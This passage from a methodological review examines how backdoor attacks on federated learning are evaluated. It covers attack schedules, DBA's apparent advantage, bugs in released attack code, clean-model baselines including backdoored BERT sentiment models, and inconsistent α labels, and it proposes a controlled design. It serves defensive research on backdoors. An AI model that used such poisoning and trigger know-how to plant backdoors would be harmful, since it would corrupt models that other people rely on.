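The attack schedule alone can reverse the ranking of two defences. The table gives the ASR of a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. Over the 300 rounds of the repeated attack, malicious clients attacked whenever the server selected them.

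| Server rule | Single round, enlarged updates | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99% | 58% |
| Krum | 76% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 60% |
| Trimmed mean | 1% | 83% |
| Norm clipping | 0% | 49% |

Krum does badly against the single-round attack because the enlarged malicious updates, though far from the honest ones, are close to each other. Suppose one paper tested Krum against a single-round attack on uneven data and another tested it against a repeated attack on IID data. Krum would look far worse in the first paper, and a reader could easily mistake the uneven data for the cause.

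Papers also differ in whether the malicious clients share one dataset. Dao and colleagues found that this greatly affects Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last. When each attacker has its own data, the malicious updates tend to point in different directions and the backdoor fades sooner. Lowering α makes the honest updates diverge in either case, but it makes the malicious updates diverge only when the attackers have separate datasets. Two papers can therefore use the same α and still test attacks under different conditions.

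Papers can report the attack success rate (ASR) as an average over the last rounds of the attack, the highest value in any round, or the value some time after the attack. RLR, for example, is a defence that adjusts the server's learning rate for each parameter according to how far clients agree on which direction to change it. The repeated fixed-trigger attack's ASR against RLR averaged 11% over the last 30 rounds, but its highest value was 100%. Against Krum, the average was 5% and the highest value 20%. RLR therefore looks similar to Krum when judged by the averages, but useless when judged by the highest values.

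Attacks can also look weaker when they are compared under the same conditions. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) ran existing attacks in one common setting and found lower success rates than the original papers had reported. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same examples instead of different examples.

### Errors in published code

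Dao and colleagues also found errors in the code that researchers released with their attacks. Image classifiers usually receive normalised pixels, whose values have been shifted and rescaled. Most of the attacks added the trigger after this step, although a real attacker could only alter the original picture. A trigger added after normalisation can contain values that no photograph would produce. The official A3FL code let triggered pixels range from −2 to 2, which Dao and colleagues consider impossible for a real input. Correcting this made the attack significantly weaker.

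Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train and test the backdoor, so a high ASR could be partly due to the model memorising images. Its attack also relabelled images from only one class, whereas attacks in most papers aim to make the model classify images from every class as the target class. The code for 3DFed miscalculated distances in the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious updates.

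These errors don't necessarily favour uneven data. If a bug pushes the ASR close to 100% on both even and uneven data, it hides any difference between them.

The benchmark also contains an inconsistency. Dao and colleagues write that A3FL and IBA reduced every detector's precision and recall to near-random or ineffective levels. But in their CIFAR-10 results, Multi-Krum's precision was 84.5% against A3FL and 81.8% against IBA, far above chance, although IBA's ASR was still 100%.

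### An advantage that came from extra attackers

DBA, the attack that splits a trigger among several clients, has a reputation for being stronger and longer-lasting than an attack with the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues traced this reputation to a confounded comparison. The original experiments compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, with a single attacker who had all of it, and the four attackers also sent more poisoned updates.

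To separate the two changes, Lian and colleagues added the missing case of four attackers who each use the complete trigger. They ran 875 paired experiments, keeping the clients, data and sequence of client selections the same within each comparison. Adding attackers raised the ASR for every random seed, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. When both versions had the same tuning, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

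They also recreated DBA's single-shot setting, in which four attackers inject enlarged updates one after another. After 100 further rounds, the split trigger's ASR was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who injected once, which matches the advantage reported for DBA. But when the four attackers used the complete trigger, their ASR was 22.8 points higher than that of the attacker who injected once. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the four attackers with the complete trigger. The benefit therefore came from injecting four times, and splitting the trigger reduced it.

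Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of multi-client backdoors, none of which had made this comparison. They also examined 15 papers that use DBA to test other methods. Of these, four don't report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight don't report whether those clients were guaranteed a place in each round.

Their own experiments show that tuning can also mislead. On small networks, the split trigger was up to 56 points behind the complete one. They had chosen the length of the attackers' local training using the complete trigger, and it was too short for the split one. When each version used its own best setting, the split trigger was level or slightly ahead. Similarly, someone who tunes an attack on IID data and runs it unchanged on uneven data may see a drop caused by the tuning.

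All 875 experiments partitioned the data with α = 0.5, so they don't measure the effect of uneven data. Experiments that vary α don't isolate that effect, because changing α also changes the attackers' data.

### What else changes when α changes

The number of poisoned images can change with the amount of data the attackers hold. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, a malicious client poisons 20 of every 64 training images, so a client with 400 images would poison 125 and one with 100 images about 31. Under the per-class Dirichlet procedure, client sizes vary more as α falls. For four attackers chosen at random from many clients, the standard deviation of the total number of images they hold is about 22% of the mean at α = 0.5 and about 50% at α = 0.1.

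The mix of classes in the attackers' data also changes. If 90% of a malicious client's 400 images already belong to the target class, the attacker has only 40 left to relabel.

Some attacks also need examples of the target class. *SPA* (2025), which proposes such an attack, describes the shortage of these examples as the main difficulty that uneven data creates for attackers. According to Syros and colleagues, fewer honest clients hold enough correctly labelled images of each class at α = 0.1, so the attackers' enlarged updates overpower the honest ones. Lowering α can therefore take target-class images away from both attackers and honest clients, and the ASR depends on which group needs them more.

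Main-task accuracy usually falls on uneven data as well. In Bouchiha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the worst-off honest client had lower accuracy on uneven data for every combination of attack and defence.

Fang and Chen found that the attack success rate of F3BA rose on two datasets as client data became more uneven, while main-task accuracy fell. They had apparently expected the opposite when they chose α = 1 for other tests. The model may have learned the backdoor more readily, or its lower accuracy may have made it easier to push towards the target class, with or without a backdoor.

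### What a clean model already does

A model that nobody has attacked can still assign triggered inputs to the target class by mistake. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, a model with 87% accuracy assigns about 1.4% of the images from other classes to any given target, and a model with 44% accuracy assigns 6.2%. If uneven training causes half of the less accurate model's errors to fall in the target class, the rate rises to 28%.

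When there are only two classes, every error on an input from the class the attacker isn't targeting counts as a success for the attacker. The sentiment model that Dao and colleagues trained on tweets was 72.7% accurate before the attack. If it misclassified positive and negative tweets at the same rate, it already labelled about 27% of negative tweets as positive.

The trigger can also cause errors in a clean model. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured this for text classifiers trained without federated learning. The table gives their results for the language model BERT on film reviews labelled positive or negative.

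| Trigger | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | 9% | 100% | 91 points |
| Sentence structure | 25% | 98% | 73 points |
| Poetic style | 79% | 93% | 14 points |

Rewriting reviews as poetry changed most of the predictions of a model without a backdoor. Some rewritten reviews no longer resembled the training data. In others, the rewriting changed the meaning and made the attacker's label correct. Shen and colleagues therefore propose measuring an attack by the difference between its success rates on a backdoored model and on a clean one.

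The same problem arises in federated learning when attackers optimise the trigger. Dao and colleagues recorded an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning, and Hao and colleagues' triggers reached 77% on a clean model. Not every attack has this problem. Alharbi and colleagues found an ASR close to zero on both IID and uneven data when they tested CIFAR-10 without an attacker.

Suppose the ASR rises from 40% on even data to 48% on uneven data, while a clean model's rate rises from 3% to 15%. The gap between the ASR and the clean model's rate then falls from 37 to 33 percentage points, even though the ASR itself rises.

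| | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 40% | 48% |
| Clean model | 3% | 15% |
| Difference | 37 points | 33 points |
| Difference as a share of the remaining images | 38.1% | 38.8% |

The ASR rose by 8 points, but the backdoor's own contribution fell by 4. The last row adjusts for the clean model's errors, which leave the backdoor fewer images to convert. Out of 1,000 images, 970 remain in the first case and 850 in the second. If the backdoored model still makes all of the clean model's errors, it converts 370 and 330 of these, or about 38% and 39%. By either calculation, uneven data no longer has an 8-point advantage.

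### "Extreme", "standard" and "IID"

Papers also describe uneven data in ways that are hard to compare. Alharbi and colleagues call α = 0.5 extreme, while Bouchiha and colleagues call it a standard choice and use it as their default. *Defending the Edge* (2025) describes data as approaching IID as α approaches 1. *SPA* uses α = 10 as its IID case, although it also tests α = 1,000.

The table compares these labels with the effective number of classes per client, assuming ten classes and a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. (In the other form of the distribution, the same α gives more uneven clients.)

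| α | Effective classes | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | Extreme (Alharbi and colleagues) |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | Extreme (Alharbi and colleagues), standard (Bouchiha and colleagues) |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | Moderate (Alharbi and colleagues) |
| 1 | 5.5 | Approaching IID (*Defending the Edge*) |
| 10 | 9.2 | IID (*SPA*) |

A paper's choice of which setting to treat as IID can hide most of an effect. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, the ASR rose by 5 points between α = 0.2 and α = 1, and by another 12 between α = 1 and α = 2.0. Someone who treated α = 1 as IID would have concluded that uneven data made little difference.

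Alharbi and colleagues tested different attacks at different values of α in their main experiments, with A3FL at 0.3, F3BA at 0.5 and DBA at 0.9. A difference in attack success rate between A3FL and DBA could therefore come from the attack or from the data distribution.

The parameter h in Yan and colleagues' work is even harder to interpret. They call it a concentration parameter, set it to 0.9 by default, and say that h = 1.0 means IID. If h were an ordinary Dirichlet α, clients would have 5.5 effective classes at 1.0 and 5.3 at 0.9, so neither partition would be IID and the two would hardly differ. Yet main-task accuracy under Krum was far lower at h = 0.9 than on their IID data. They cite an earlier attack paper for the method of dividing the images, which uses group assignment. Under that method, a value of 1 would give each group a single class, which is the opposite of IID.

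The IID data may have come from a separate random split that was only labelled h = 1.0. In that case, h = 0.9 could be an ordinary Dirichlet α, and the non-IID data would be considerably more uneven than a value so close to 1 suggests. The paper's code or a table of each client's class counts would settle the question.

### How to isolate the effect of uneven data

A sound experiment would run the same attack on IID and uneven data, each with and without the defence. Let N be the ASR with no defence and D the ASR with the defence, both after subtracting the clean model's rate. The change due to the defence working less well is then

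(D_uneven − D_IID) − (N_uneven − N_IID)

Suppose an attack's success rate without a defence (N) falls from 60% to 50% when the client data becomes uneven, while its success rate with the defence (D) rises from 10% to 45%. The defence lowered the success rate by 50 points on even data but by only 5 on uneven data, so it became 45 points less effective. Without the two runs that have no defence, the same rise in D could mean that the model learned the backdoor more easily. The attack should be weak enough to keep N well below 100%, so that N has room to rise.

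Each of these four cases needs a clean model trained on the same partition, for the same number of rounds and with the same server rule. The clients that would have been malicious should train honestly on their own data, so that the model still learns from their examples. Testing this model on inputs with the attack's trigger shows whether uneven data alone makes it more likely to predict the target class. Papers should also report main-task accuracy with every ASR, because a low ASR can come from a model that has learned very little.

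The number of malicious clients, malicious updates and poisoned images should also stay fixed, as should the attackers' weight in the average. The researcher can set aside the attackers' images first and divide only the rest among the honest clients. Any change in ASR then comes from the honest clients' data. A separate run could measure the effect of the attackers' data by making only that data uneven and keeping the honest clients' data IID.

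Testing several random partitions at each α rules out a result that depends on one lucky draw. Repeating the training on a single partition measures only the randomness of training. The cases being compared should also use the same sequence of client selections. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, a lone attacker has a 12% chance of never taking part in a 20-round window, and its absence could easily be mistaken for an effect of the data.

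Five partitions may be too few to show a statistically significant difference. As Lian and colleagues note, if five paired differences all have the same sign, the two-sided p-value of a simple sign test is 0.0625. With six it is 0.031. Papers should also report the result of each run, because some backdoors either succeed or fail completely. If three runs end at 95% and two at 5%, the average is 59%, which is not close to the result of any run.

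This is feasible on small image datasets. Three data settings (IID and two values of α), two server rules, attacked and clean models, six partitions and two training seeds make 144 runs per attack. Tuning the attack and the defence separately for each data setting would add more runs, but it would rule out differences caused by tuning that suits only one setting.

Papers should make the ASR available for each client, not only the average or maximum. The maximum can rise even when the average doesn't. Suppose 17 honest clients have normally distributed ASRs with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest will be about 49% on average. If uneven data raises the standard deviation to 15 points without changing the mean, the highest will be about 67% on average.
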